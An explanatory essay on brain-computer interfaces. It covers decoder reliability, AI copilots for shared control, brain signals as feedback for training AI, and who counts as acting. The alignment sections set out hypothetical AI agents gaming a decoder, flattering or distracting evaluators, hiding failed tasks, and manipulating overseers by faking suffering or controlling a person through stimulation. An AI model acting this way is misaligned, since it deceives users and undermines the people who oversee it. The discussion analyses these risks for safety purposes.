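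Researchers often say that 15 to 30% of people can't control an EEG-based BCI, a problem many call "BCI illiteracy", but the percentage depends on what counts as control. In 2003 Christoph Guger's group tested 99 visitors to an exhibition, who imagined movements to choose between two options after less than half an hour of training. About 93% of them were right at least 60% of the time, but only about a fifth exceeded 80% accuracy. The failure rate is therefore about 7% if control requires 60% accuracy, and about 80% if it requires more than 80% accuracy. By Wolpaw's formula, 60% accuracy with two options conveys only 0.03 bits per choice, so the lower standard is very lenient.

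Reliability also depends on the type of signal. In 2009 the same group tested a speller based on flashing letters, and 73% of 81 people spelled a five-letter word without a mistake, while under 3% got no letters right.

Margaret Thompson criticised the term in 2019, arguing that it treats failure as a trait of the user when the technology may be at fault, and that the research doesn't show such a trait exists. This seems right, because someone who fails with one task, one decoder and one hour of training might still succeed with a different task or decoder, or with more training.

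*Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), the published version of the work by Lee and colleagues, reports in its supplement that the researchers also tested two other people with paralysed legs for one day each. Neither produced clear enough signals when attempting leg movements. The researchers didn't look for other movements or mental tasks that might have worked, and they say these people may still be able to use a BCI. But readers who see only the results for S2 will overestimate how often the system works.

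One hope for EEG foundation models is that they will work on new people immediately, which would make it easier to try several tasks. These are large networks trained on recordings from many people, then adapted to a task. So far the gains are small. *Are Large Brainwave Foundation Models Capable Yet?* (2025) found that they beat ordinary networks by only 0.9 to 1.2%, despite having millions of parameters instead of thousands. In 2026 Dongrui Wu's group compared 12 foundation models with smaller specialised ones on 13 data sets, including tests on people whose data was not used in training. The small models remained competitive on many tasks, and larger foundation models did not consistently do better. More data may change this, but so far making models larger has not been enough to overcome differences between people.

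### Commands nobody gave

In many laboratory tests, the computer tells the person when to give a command. A device in daily use also has to recognise when the person isn't giving one. Edelman and colleagues note that continuous drone flight often requires this kind of self-paced control.

Suppose the arm's decoder decides once a second whether the woman is giving a command, and is wrong 1% of the time when she isn't. In an hour when she gives no commands, it makes 3,600 decisions, so the arm will make about 36 movements she didn't intend. Even with 99% specificity, these errors are frequent enough that few people would feel safe having a hot drink near the arm.

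The simplest remedy is to require several detections in a row. The table assumes that the decoder has an 80% chance of detecting a real command each second, and that its errors are independent.

| Rule | False commands per hour | Average wait for a real command |
|---|---|---|
| One detection | 36 | 1.3 seconds |
| Two in a row | 0.36 | 2.8 seconds |
| Three in a row | 0.004 | 4.8 seconds |

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If she chews a biscuit for several seconds, the muscle activity may cause a run of false alarms. If each false alarm has a 30% chance of being followed by another in the next second, requiring two in a row still lets through about 11 an hour.

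The computer could also require confirmation, showing "Move the arm?" and acting only if it detects a second command within three seconds. A false alarm has about a 3% chance of being followed by another in that time, so about one unwanted movement an hour would remain, while over 99% of real commands would go through. But each real command would take longer, and she would see the question 36 times an hour when she hadn't given a command.

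Dwell time lets the user select something by holding still over it, without a separate "click" signal. In one condition of the copilot study, the robot arm tried to grasp whenever it stayed within a 6 cm radius for four seconds. Moving one block therefore took at least eight seconds of waiting, four to pick it up and four to put it down. A user who pauses over an object to think will also trigger a grasp.

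Finally, the device can have an idle state in which it ignores commands. If she switches the arm on for only ten minutes an hour, the 36 false commands fall to six. But she needs a dependable way to switch it on, and doing so adds a step to every use. T15 turns his cursor decoder on and off by looking at a button, which works because he can still control his eyes. A switch that relied on a noisy brain signal would also produce false activations, and could leave the user unable to turn the device on.

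### High scores that don't come from the brain signal

A decoder can also look reliable because of how researchers tested it. In 2017 Concetto Spampinato and colleagues reported that a network could tell from EEG alone which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. It was right about 83% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. They had shown all 50 pictures of one kind in a row, then all 50 of the next.

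EEG changes slowly for reasons unrelated to pictures, such as drying electrode gel or growing boredom. In the copilot study, for example, the EEG alone was enough to tell whether a recording came from the first or second half of a session. In Spampinato's experiment, the training and test examples for each kind of object came from the same 25 seconds, so the network could classify them by when the EEG was recorded instead of by the object shown.

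Jeffrey Siskind's group tested this explanation in 2021. When they showed the pictures in random order, accuracy fell to about chance. When they then relabeled the pictures according to when they had appeared, regardless of what they showed, accuracy rose again. Researchers could easily make the same mistake with the woman at the table. If they record her wanting tea for ten minutes and then wanting coffee for ten minutes, a decoder may learn to distinguish early recordings from late ones. Mixing the tea and coffee recordings prevents this, and testing on another day, with the conditions in a different order, would expose it.

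Test scores for systems that turn EEG into text can also mislead. The usual test gave the model the correct earlier words at every step. If the sentence is "she drank a cup of tea", the model is given "she drank a cup of" and only has to supply the next word, which a language model can often do without any EEG. If it wrongly says "coffee", it still receives "tea" before the next step. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024), Hyejeong Jo and colleagues tested several models with random noise in place of the EEG, and the models scored about as well or even better.

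A decoder that performs as well on noise as on EEG hasn't been shown to use brain signals, though decoding text from EEG may still be possible. Testing a decoder on noise takes little work, and the same test applies to any system that combines a weak brain signal with a strong guess about what the user wants.

### Sharing control with a machine

In shared control, a machine's action depends on both the decoded signal and the machine's own estimate of what the person wants. One way to combine them is to blend two commands:

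v = (1 − α) · v_user + α · v_machine

Here v is the arm's velocity and α is the machine's share of the control. Suppose the decoder's output is 4 cm/s to the left, towards the tea, but the machine predicts that the woman wants the coffee, so its command is 4 cm/s to the right. With α at 0.5, the arm stays still. With α at 0.75, it moves right at 2 cm/s. Designers often increase α when the machine is more confident about the goal, so an overconfident machine gets more control than it should.

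The machine can estimate the goal using Bayes' rule, as in the grid example earlier. The prior probability that each object is the goal might come from the user's habits, the time of day or what a camera shows. Language models provide a similar prior for decoded speech.

Alternatively, the machine can act and the person can object. *Multiagent Copilot Approach for Shared Autonomy* (2023) describes a system in which a learning agent navigated and the user's error signals influenced its choices during the task. The paper notes that such signals only let the user allow or stop what the machine proposes, and it instead combines deliberate EEG commands with a learning agent.

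### What AI copilots have achieved

The best-known recent system is by Lee and colleagues. They tested it with S2 and three people without paralysis, who actually moved their hands and feet. In the first task, participants moved a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets and held it there for half a second. The copilot, a neural network, received the cursor's positions and the decoded velocities. It assigned a probability to each target, which then attracted the cursor in proportion to that probability. The researchers trained the network on simulated decoder output because reinforcement learning would have needed far more data than they could record.

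The 2026 review *Converging Frontiers in Neural Signal Decoding and Flexible Bioelectronics Integration* reports that the copilot raised the number of targets hit per minute by a factor of 2.1 in the people without paralysis and 3.9 in S2. The 2024 preprint gave 2.3 and 4.3. The copilot saved time mainly at the end of each movement. The cursor first touched the target only slightly sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant, but the median time needed to settle on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05. This help is fairly harmless because by then the user has nearly shown which target they want.

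In the second task, participants moved coloured blocks to coloured crosses with a robot arm. A camera located the blocks and crosses. The copilot didn't steer, but it picked up a block whenever the arm came within 2.54 cm of it, and put it down in the same way at a cross. Without the copilot, participants had to use the four-second dwell. The supplement gives the number of successful trials when they had to move one particular block to one particular cross:

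| Participant | Without the copilot | With the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| S2 (paralysed legs) | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| H1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| H2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| H4 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The copilot clearly helped everyone. The figure most often quoted for S2, 93%, comes from a test in which he had to move four blocks in a set order and could correct his mistakes. It is the share of blocks that ended up on the right cross. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that this took him about six and a half minutes. In a different test, where a wrong block or a time limit ended the trial, he succeeded 31% of the time.

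Eduardo Fernández, a neuroengineer who was not involved in the study, commented in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) that it had only one patient and that its tasks did not simulate daily life. He also said that the AI helps without taking control away from the user, but Lee and colleagues warn that shared control may reduce users' autonomy and frustrate them. Their supplement includes a small example from an early trial with S2, in which the copilot's rule for choosing between objects made the arm pick up a different block from the one he was supposed to move next.

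Later work has not yet taken copilots far beyond this setting, and the 2026 review lists unknown targets and changing surroundings as future work. The error-damping method described earlier gives more modest help, because it doesn't have to guess a goal. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), another review, finds that most shared-control systems follow fixed rules instead of adapting to the user, and that the field has no standard way to evaluate them.

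### When the copilot overrules the user

Suppose cup A holds the woman's usual tea and cup B holds coffee. From her habits, the copilot gives A a prior of 0.9 and B a prior of 0.1. Today she wants the coffee, and her brain signal favours B by 3 to 1. The probability of B is then

(0.1 × 3) / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25

so the arm takes A. The decoder was right about what she wanted, and the copilot applied Bayes' rule correctly, yet she gets the wrong cup. Two signals of this strength would only bring the probability up to 50%. She would need three, provided that they were independent.

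Now suppose that she really does want tea nine times out of ten, and that the decoder favours the right cup 75% of the time, always by 3 to 1. The 9 to 1 odds on tea outweigh the decoder's 3 to 1, so the arm takes the tea whichever cup the signal favours. The copilot is therefore right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for the decoder alone, and a study that reported only the average would show an improvement. But when she wants coffee, her chance of getting it falls from 75% to zero.

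The copilot could do better by asking when a mistake would be expensive. Suppose it takes 60 seconds to undo a wrong choice and 5 seconds to answer a question. When the signal favours B, there is a 25% chance that A is wrong, for an expected loss of 15 seconds, so asking is worthwhile. When the signal favours A, the chance that she wants B is under 4%, for an expected loss of about 2 seconds, so the arm should go ahead. If she always answers correctly, the results are:

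| System | Right cup overall | When she wants tea | When she wants coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder alone | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Copilot | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Copilot that asks | 97.5% | 100% | 75% |

It would ask in 30% of cases, adding an average of 1.5 seconds per drink. It is hard to get a reliable answer from someone who needs help because their brain signals are unreliable.

A copilot that learns from its own behaviour could make the problem worse. If its prior comes from ten drinks, nine of them tea, and the arm then fetches tea ten more times whatever she wants, tea will make up 19 of the 20 drinks and its prior will rise from 0.9 to 0.95, although her tastes haven't changed. Recalibration can have a similar effect. If the system treats whatever the arm fetched as what she wanted, it will label her brain activity "tea" when she wanted coffee but got tea, and the decoder will gradually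 lose the ability to tell the two apart.

### Measuring whether the user got what they wanted

Lee and colleagues told participants which target to aim for, and all the targets were equally likely, so their results don't show what happens when the user wants something the copilot considers unlikely. To test this, researchers would have to let people choose, and record the choice through a separate, reliable channel before the arm moves. For example, someone who can speak could tell a researcher in another room, and T15 could use his eye tracker.

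The study would also need enough trials in which people want the less likely option. If they want the coffee one time in ten, 32 trials will contain only about three such cases, too few to notice if all of them failed. The researchers could ask participants to choose the coffee more often while keeping the copilot's prior at 0.9, then report the results for likely and unlikely choices separately. Participants should also change their minds halfway through some trials, because a copilot that has already selected a goal may be hard to redirect.

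A task can also end correctly despite mistakes along the way. For the four-block task, the supplement to the copilot study reports the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the arm's sequence of actions into the one the participant was told to carry out. If the arm picks up the red block by mistake, puts it back and then does everything correctly, the outcome is perfect but the edit distance is 2. The edit distance doesn't show whose mistake it was, so researchers would also have to compare each wrong action with the decoded command at that moment.

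Users may care about staying in control even when the outcome is good. In a 2018 paper, Siddhartha Srinivasa's group compared two ways of sharing control of a robot arm. One let people finish faster and do less, but they were divided over which they preferred because some valued control more than speed.

The most revealing test, suggested earlier for replayed EEG, is to shuffle the brain signals between trials or replace them with noise. If the success rate hardly changes, the copilot is doing the task with little input from the user. In the two-cup example, the copilot would still be right 90% of the time if the woman took off the electrodes.

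## Could brain signals help AI systems follow human values?

The "alignment problem" is the difficulty of getting AI systems to act in line with what people intend and value. Chatbot developers address part of it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot using people's judgements of its answers. Some researchers want to record these people's brain activity and use it alongside or instead of their judgements.

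### The case for recording the evaluator

Suppose the woman asks a chatbot about her medication and gets a 200-word answer with one false sentence. If she gives it a thumbs down, the developer learns that something was wrong, but not which sentence. Her brain reacts to individual words within a second, so a recording might show where the problem was. Gherman and Zander (2025), in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, point out that ratings come only after the answer is complete and don't include a reason. They suggest using an eye tracker to match each brain response to the text that caused it. Error responses are also involuntary, as Kim notes, so she wouldn't have to stop reading to give feedback.

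A rating also leaves out most of what the rater was thinking. She might give two answers four stars each, although she was sure about the first and hesitated over the second. Donoso (2026) argues in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* that because voluntary actions originate in the brain, a person's brain activity should contain all the information in their observable actions and much more. The paper suggests that fMRI could pick up confidence, novelty, effort and self-control as well as value. Because such recordings are expensive, Donoso would save them for the most valuable steps of training, including a variant of RLHF called "reinforcement learning from human brain".

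The essay *WBE and DRL* suggests using brain activity as the reward where explicit labels are hard to get, for example for moral judgements or feelings of fairness. Thorsten Zander believes that passive brain-computer interfaces may offer the most concrete path to solving the alignment problem, according to Foresight Institute's *Thorsten Zander on How we could teach AI empathy using brain signals*. He co-founded Zander Labs, which works on these interfaces, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

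*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* summarises a two-hour meeting of 16 researchers and specialists, who listed six ways neurotechnology might help AI follow human values. One was to use BCIs to create a reward signal, which could come from testing people's reactions to the AI's hypothetical actions or from measuring well-being across humanity. The participants expected the approaches with the most potential to be the least feasible and the slowest to develop, and thought they might not be ready before AI reaches human-level generality.

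Donoso's argument shows that brain activity contains more information than behaviour does. But some of that extra information is about reactions the person chose not to act on. A juror may feel an instant dislike of the defendant and set it aside. A developer who trained an AI on the juror's brain activity would have to decide whether the dislike or the effort to ignore it reflected the value the AI should learn.

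### Decoding reactions to text

Gherman and Zander, who both worked for Zander Labs, tested whether EEG can reveal how readers judge a statement. They analysed data from 13 people chosen for their egalitarian views. The participants watched news clips and then read statements one word at a time. The last word determined whether a statement fitted their views, as in "Women in Iran deserve more independence." In a second task, the statements were true or false, such as "A baby cat is called a puppy."

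The decoder distinguished morally charged words from neutral ones with 78% accuracy and false statements from true ones with 66% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Both figures come from calibration, and the accuracy for true and false statements fell on new data. The decoder could not tell agreement from disagreement better than chance. An AI guided by it might learn that a topic matters to the reader, but would not learn what position the reader takes.

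Even the 78% may overstate how well the decoder detects moral reactions. The charged words always ended the statement, after a short pause, while neutral words such as "should" and "idea" came in the middle. The researchers acknowledge that the two groups of words also differed in meaning and emotional force.

The 66% figure allows a rough test of the claim that brain signals give denser feedback. By Wolpaw's formula, a two-way decision at that accuracy conveys 0.075 bits, so 200 words would give 15 bits, compared with at most one bit for a thumbs up or down. But that total applies only if half of the words are wrong. If only four of the 200 are wrong, and the decoder is equally accurate for right and wrong words, the total falls to about 1.2 bits. The decoder would flag two or three of the wrong words and about 67 correct ones. A decoder with 95% accuracy would be far more useful, because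 it would flag nearly all the wrong words and only about ten correct ones.

### Guiding an image generator with EEG

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used satisfaction decoded from EEG to decide when an image needed more work. Ten healthy participants each judged 130 images against the prompts that had produced them. They looked at each image for three seconds, pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied", and then judged it again. The researchers dropped every trial in which the two judgements differed. Their best decoder used EEG recorded before the button press and was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

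In the full system, if the decoder puts the probability of satisfaction below 50%, a language model that can process images criticises the picture and rewrites the prompt. The image generator then makes a new picture, up to five times. The EEG determines only whether the system tries again, and the language model gets no information from it about what is wrong with the picture.

Five people rated the results, and the final images scored better than the first ones for all seven image generators. The table shows three of the generators. The last column gives a rough estimate of the results if rewriting the prompt had no effect, so that each new image was as likely to be satisfactory as the first. It assumes that the decoder recognises 80.7% of satisfactory images and 80.7% of unsatisfactory ones.

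| Image generator | First image satisfactory | Final image satisfactory | Expected if rewriting did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3% | 28% | 10% |
| Doubao-seedream-4-0 | 58% | 95% | 85% |
| GPT-4o Image | 65% | 92% | 88% |

With the two stronger generators, simply retrying until the decoder detects satisfaction could explain most of the improvement. With Stable Diffusion XL, rewriting the prompts probably produced much of the improvement, and a language model can do that without EEG. Zhang and colleagues argue that steady improvement over five rounds shows that the EEG feedback helps, but repeated criticism by the language model could produce the same trend. They compared the final images only with the first ones. A better control would revise every image a fixed number of times, or let the language model decide when to stop.

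The decoder learned from button presses, so at best it reproduces answers that participants could have given by pressing a button. The researchers developed it for people who can't speak or move easily, for whom a reliable yes or no could be very valuable. The experiment doesn't show that EEG reveals preferences that ratings miss, which would require labels with information that the ratings lack.

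### What mouse movements can do

Brain recordings also compete with cheaper signals that people give off without trying. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 online workers as they questioned chatbots, and estimated their gaze from webcam video. The workers made 695 choices between two answers shown side by side. Models predicted these choices with about 55% accuracy from the text alone, and with 64% accuracy when mouse and gaze data were added. People tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read more of it.

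The researchers then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences. Another language model scored the small models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after this training.

| Source of the preferences | Accuracy in predicting choices | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| The workers' actual choices | | 0.11 |

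Adding gaze to the mouse data improved the predictions slightly but nearly halved the gain from training. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model had fitted noise in the gaze data, which could easily happen with EEG too. The low score for the workers' actual choices is harder to interpret because the researchers used a different training method for them. The other methods gave more weight to confident predictions, which wasn't possible here because the workers had not said how confident they were.

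The 64% here and the 80.7% for EEG don't show that EEG is better, because Zhang and colleagues fitted their decoder to images that each participant had judged consistently, many of them with obvious flaws, while Chang and colleagues used answers that were often about equally good. A fair comparison would record ratings, mouse movements, gaze and EEG from the same people as they judge the same outputs, then measure what the EEG adds. EEG would have to add quite a lot to be worth using, because most people who use a chatbot on a computer already have a mouse and few would put on an electrode cap.

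### Flaws that evaluators miss

If the woman believes the chatbot's false sentence about her medication, her brain will not register an error. Training on brain signals could make such unnoticed errors more common. Suppose a chatbot can answer in two styles. In the first, 10% of answers contain an error, and readers notice 90% of them. In the second, 30% contain an error, but the explanations are so fluent that readers notice only 10% of them. A perfect decoder of noticed errors would penalise 9% of answers in the first style and 3% in the second, so training would favour the style that is wrong three times as often.

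Neither of the EEG studies tests this. Gherman and Zander removed the statements that participants misjudged or were unsure about, so their 66% applies only to errors that participants recognised. Chang and colleagues note that modern chatbots rarely make errors that would be obvious to someone who doesn't know the topic.

Developers could use expert evaluators, or have a second AI system point out possible errors before the evaluator reacts. The brain may also register something odd in a sentence that the reader goes on to accept. To test this, researchers could plant errors in a text and examine brain responses only to those that readers marked as correct. Gherman and Zander excluded about nine trials per person from their true-or-false task, far too few for such a test. Deliberate ratings also miss errors that the evaluator doesn't recognize, so an evaluator's ignorance is no reason to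 prefer ratings to EEG, but it means EEG alone can't solve the problem.

### Reactions people would take back

Suppose the chatbot tells the woman that giving up physiotherapy would be a mistake. She is annoyed, but glad the next day that it said so. An AI trained on her first reaction would learn to keep quiet. Her brain's reward response to an answer she enjoys isn't a safe guide either, because it may mix wanting with liking.

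People who rate AI answers are often hasty, and they may give the rating they think is expected of them. A brain recording might show that an evaluator hesitated, and the developer could then ask again. To test whether recordings help, researchers could ask evaluators what they think of the same answer a week later. If the first rating and the brain data together predicted the later judgement better than the rating alone, the recording would have captured something that the rating missed. Brian Knutson's shopping experiment gives limited grounds for hope, since brain data added little to people's own ratings when predicting what they would buy.

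Zhang and colleagues dropped the trials in which participants changed their minds, although this kind of study needs those trials. They reasoned that an ambiguous judgement doesn't produce a clear signal. If so, the method will work worst on questions that people find difficult, including many about values.

Supporters value brain signals because they are fast and unguarded, but people need time to reconsider a reaction. If researchers wait until the person has thought it over, the signal will be about as slow as a rating.

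### Outputs that fool the decoder

Learning agents can tolerate a fair amount of random decoding error. In the follow-up robot simulation described earlier, Kim and colleagues found that rewards from nearly all 12 people's decoders sped up learning, even when a decoder was only moderately accurate. But training also pushes an agent toward high-scoring outputs, and some of those will score highly because the decoder is wrong about them.

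Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad but gets the highest possible score from the decoder. If a system generates 10 outputs and keeps the one with the best score, there is about a 1% chance that the 10 include such an output. With 1,000 outputs the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. A decoder that makes this mistake so rarely would do very well in an ordinary test, but a system that generated enough outputs would nearly always select a bad one.

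To fool an EEG decoder, an output would have to act through the viewer's brain or body. For example, if satisfied participants smiled more during calibration, the decoder might have learned to detect facial muscle activity. An image generator could then score well with pictures that are funny but don't match the prompt.

This kind of search is slow with a live viewer, because someone who judges an image every ten seconds gets through only 360 an hour. Replacing the viewer with a reward model removes this safeguard, because the agent can then try millions of outputs. Developers can limit the damage by stopping training early, refitting the decoder to the agent's new outputs, and checking a random sample against deliberate ratings. The last two require more feedback from people, which reduces the effort that brain signals were supposed to save.

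### Pleasing the evaluator

Even with a perfect decoder, an agent would still have a reason to influence the person it is connected to. If honest criticism satisfies an essay's author 40% of the time and praise 80%, an agent rewarded for satisfaction will learn to praise. An agent rewarded when the person's brain shows no error response could learn to tell a joke just as it reports a failed task, because a distracted person notices fewer mistakes. It might also learn to produce exciting material that holds people's attention without helping them.

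niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, describes a more extreme danger. If a device can also stimulate the brain, a misaligned AI might use it to take control of the person. niplav accepts that a device that only records avoids this, although an AI with access to the recordings might learn about human psychology faster. niplav also describes an attack that needs no BCI. An AI that knows how its overseers inspect its internal workings could change them to display something manipulative, such as apparent signs that it is suffering.

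Deliberate ratings also reward flattery, but a person who notices the flattery can give a low rating. Suppressing a moment of pleasure is much harder. Kim counts the involuntary nature of the signal as an advantage, but it also makes it harder for evaluators to avoid rewarding flattery they have noticed. Zander sees a similar danger outside AI training. According to Foresight Institute, he warns that social networks could exploit unconscious brain reactions to manipulate people, and he doubts that regulation alone will prevent it.

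Developers can remove some of the incentive by showing a proposed action to someone it won't affect and recording that person's reaction before the agent acts. The agent would then gain nothing by changing the user's mood afterwards, though it could still make its plans sound better than they are. The workshop's idea of testing reactions to hypothetical actions would fit this arrangement. Its idea of measuring well-being across humanity is riskier, because an AI rewarded according to that measurement would have a reason to influence everyone, and no unaffected group would remain for comparison.

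### Whose reactions count?

Suppose three people share a robot, and perfect decoders measure their satisfaction with one plan as 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and with another as 0.6 each. The first plan has the higher average and would win a vote by two to one, but the second is much better for the third person. Even perfect decoding would not show which plan the robot should choose, because that depends on a view about fairness.

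Even taking the average requires deciding how to scale each person's response. If one person's EEG response is twice as large as another's, she may care more, or her skull may weaken the signal less. A designer could rescale everyone's responses to the same range, but that treats all three as caring equally. Donoso mentions methods for making different people's brain recordings comparable. These can help a decoder work for more people, but they can't determine how much weight each person's reaction deserves.

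RLHF also has to combine people's preferences, and its developers have to choose a rule for doing so. A personal assistant that learns from one user avoids much of this problem until its actions affect someone else. The moral-judgement experiment offers little guidance on such conflicts because Gherman and Zander recruited people with similar views.

### Would faster feedback be enough?

niplav, who claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment, has collected arguments about BCIs more generally. Several are favourable. A person with a BCI could serve as part of an AI's reward function, by signalling how desirable different outcomes would be. They might also follow an AI's reasoning as it happens and spot undesirable steps, or take over the parts of a system most likely to go wrong, such as long-term planning. BCIs could also help researchers understand the brain and perhaps eventually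 emulate one.

niplav's main argument against them is that a BCI only speeds up what people can already do with a keyboard. If it makes a supervisor twice as effective, the advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable. A very capable AI would also have to wait for the slower human, so developers might prefer systems without one. If its goals conflicted with the human's, it would have a reason to remove the human's influence. BCIs would help people who make AI more powerful as much as those who make it safer. Money spent on them might also do more good elsewhere, for example in interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of neural networks. The sums are already substantial. Germany's cybersecurity agency has put €30 million into passive BCI research, according to *Teaching AI empathy using brain signals*, the podcast listing for Zander's interview.

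After weighing these arguments, niplav valued BCI research for alignment about 1.5 times as highly as before, but still did not consider it a serious approach. The argument about speed is convincing against a BCI that just replaces a keyboard, but weaker against Donoso's proposal, which depends on brain activity containing information that people can't or don't type. The EEG experiments above have not found such information.

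### Other uses for the recordings

Training pushes an agent towards whatever earns reward, which can include fooling the decoder or manipulating the evaluator. A developer could instead keep the brain signal out of training and use it as one check among several. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 answers are bad, and a decoder flags 70% of the bad ones and 20% of the others. It would flag 14 bad answers and 196 good ones, so expert reviewers could read 210 answers instead of 1,000 and still see most of the bad ones. The false alarms would waste some of their time, but the AI would not learn from them.

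Such a check would still miss flaws that the original readers didn't notice, so developers would also need fact-checking and reviews of randomly chosen answers. If they kept releasing whichever version of the AI caused the fewest flags, they would gradually select for outputs that fool the decoder or please the reader.

Brain recordings could also help researchers study how people form values. The workshop listed this use separately from reward signals. One suggestion was to investigate Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that the brain has innate mechanisms that contribute to moral reasoning, and to build something similar into an AI if the claim is correct. This research could use slow methods such as fMRI and would not require ordinary users to wear a device. Researchers could also correct a mistaken result more easily before it affected anyone. But niplav doubts that the brain keeps its ultimate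 values separate from its habits and intermediate aims. If it doesn't, there may be no distinct mechanism to copy.

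## Who is acting when a brain signal steers a machine?

A woman who controls a robot arm with her brain signals is annoyed with a visitor and pictures the arm knocking over his cup. The decoder mistakes this for a command, and the arm knocks the cup over. Whether she knocked it over depends partly on what counts as an action.

On the standard account in philosophy, an event is an action if an intention causes it in the right way. The qualifier "in the right way" is meant to exclude some events that intentions cause. Suppose Bob intends to shoot the sheriff, and the thought makes him so nervous that his finger cramps and the gun goes off. His intention caused the shot, but it seems wrong to count the shot as his action. Many philosophers conclude that the person must also control the movement.

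Steffen Steinert and colleagues applied this account to BCIs in 2019 and distinguished three forms of control. Executory control is the power to start a movement, guidance control is the power to adjust it while it is happening, and veto control is the power to stop it. They suggest that an action requires executory or guidance control, and that veto control alone is not enough.

### An attempt, a daydream and a reaction

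If the woman tries to move her hand left to get the tea and the robotic arm goes left, she has acted, although her body stayed still. She has still acted if the arm plans its own path to the cup, because she started the movement, even though she has little guidance control over it.

Steinert and colleagues call such actions "non-basic" because the user does them by doing something else. People normally just raise an arm, whereas a BCI user raises a robot arm by imagining a movement. The term fits someone who imagines squeezing a hand to push a cursor sideways, but it fits T15 less well, since he stopped thinking about his hand and moved the cursor by "intuition". With enough practice, acting through a BCI may differ little from ordinary movement.

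The spilled cup is closer to Bob's cramp. The woman may have wished for the spill, but she hadn't decided to cause it. *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* separates mental processes from "doings", which are mental processes that someone acts upon, and it counts deliberate imagining as a doing. By that standard, if she pictured the spill on purpose, imagining it was something she did, but she did not intend the spill itself.

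In *When Thinking is Doing*, Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu (2020) use the label "I" for whatever turns a plan into the start of an action. Someone reading the paper may spend half an hour intending to make coffee before getting up to do it, and nobody can identify what changes at the moment they get up. Rainey and colleagues argue that a BCI would have to detect this "I" to give its user full control, and they doubt that it can. Kunz and colleagues' speech experiments give some reason to question that doubt, because their decoder learned to ignore inner speech while still responding to attempted speech.

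Suppose the woman's brain reacts when the arm passes over her laptop, and the arm changes its policy. No intention of hers caused the reaction, so on Steinert and colleagues' account the change is not her action. The same goes for the volunteers in Zander's 2016 experiment, who guided a cursor without knowing it. But putting on the electrodes to train the arm is an action. If she knows what the arm is learning and could switch the learning off, she may also be responsible for leaving it on.

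### Where the philosophers disagree

Rainey and colleagues judge responsibility by how much control people had, what they could foresee and what they intended. If Sam punches Alex and then claims he didn't mean to, few people will believe him, because people control their arms well. If a user's brain-controlled robot arm punches someone, the same claim deserves consideration. The user may have pictured the punch involuntarily, or the decoder may have mistaken other brain activity for a command to punch.

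Poor control doesn't automatically excuse the user, however. Users know that their devices sometimes misfire, so using one near other people could be reckless. Rainey and colleagues argue that blame depends on whether the person needs the device. If Nina, who depends on a BCI wheelchair, hits a bystander, she deserves some latitude, and more blame would fall on Rick, who can walk and drives one for fun, for the same accident. Rainey and colleagues compare this latitude to the "reasonable adjustments" that British employers must make for disabled staff.

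This seems fair as a judgment about blame, because Nina has a much better reason to take the risk, but the bystander's leg hurts just as much.

In 2013, Pim Haselager raised the concern that users of brain-computer interfaces may be unsure whether the resulting behaviour is their own, even when it succeeds. Many of these interfaces add an intelligent device to make up for weak signals, and control can pass from the user to the device without any sign that it has. This uncertainty matters in law because many crimes require a guilty mind.

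The three views differ on an arm that predicts what the woman wants and fetches it unless she objects. Steinert and colleagues would say she isn't acting, because they think acting requires using control, not just having it available. Rainey and colleagues could still hold her partly responsible, because they treat using a BCI as similar to using a complicated tool, and people are responsible for the foreseeable failures of tools they choose to use. Haselager would ask whether she can tell that the arm started by itself.

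Steinert's and Rainey's groups agree that the law needs to change. The US Model Penal Code defines an act as a bodily movement, so someone who deliberately attacked a person with a BCI-controlled arm might not have committed an "act".

### Do users feel that they did it?

Experiments can partly test Haselager's worry. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) had 15 people move a cursor left or right by imagining clasping the hand on that side. The researchers sometimes delayed the cursor, reversed it or disconnected it from the EEG. After each trial, participants answered yes or no to whether they had felt in control of the cursor.

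| What the cursor did | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Followed the decoder without added delay | 84% |
| Followed the decoder 3.75 seconds late | 58% |
| Went the opposite way, with or without a delay | 20–34% |
| Moved at random | 39% |

The first three rows are based on eight of the participants, and the last on all 15. Delays of under a second made no measurable difference, although delays of 0.15 to 0.3 seconds can weaken people's sense of controlling their own bodies. Perhaps this is because people who can't yet rely on a BCI are used to waiting for it to respond.

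Participants' answers depended most on whether the cursor went where they were supposed to send it. Once Evans and colleagues accounted for this, the decoder's accuracy explained only 0.07% of the remaining variation. Participants felt that they were moving the cursor even when it moved randomly, as long as it happened to go the right way.

Other studies point the same way:

- *Mine Works Better* describes an experiment with a robotic avatar in which people rated their sense of agency at 3.1 out of 7 when 80% of their attempts worked. When the researchers added fake successes to bring the total to 90%, the rating rose to 4.6.
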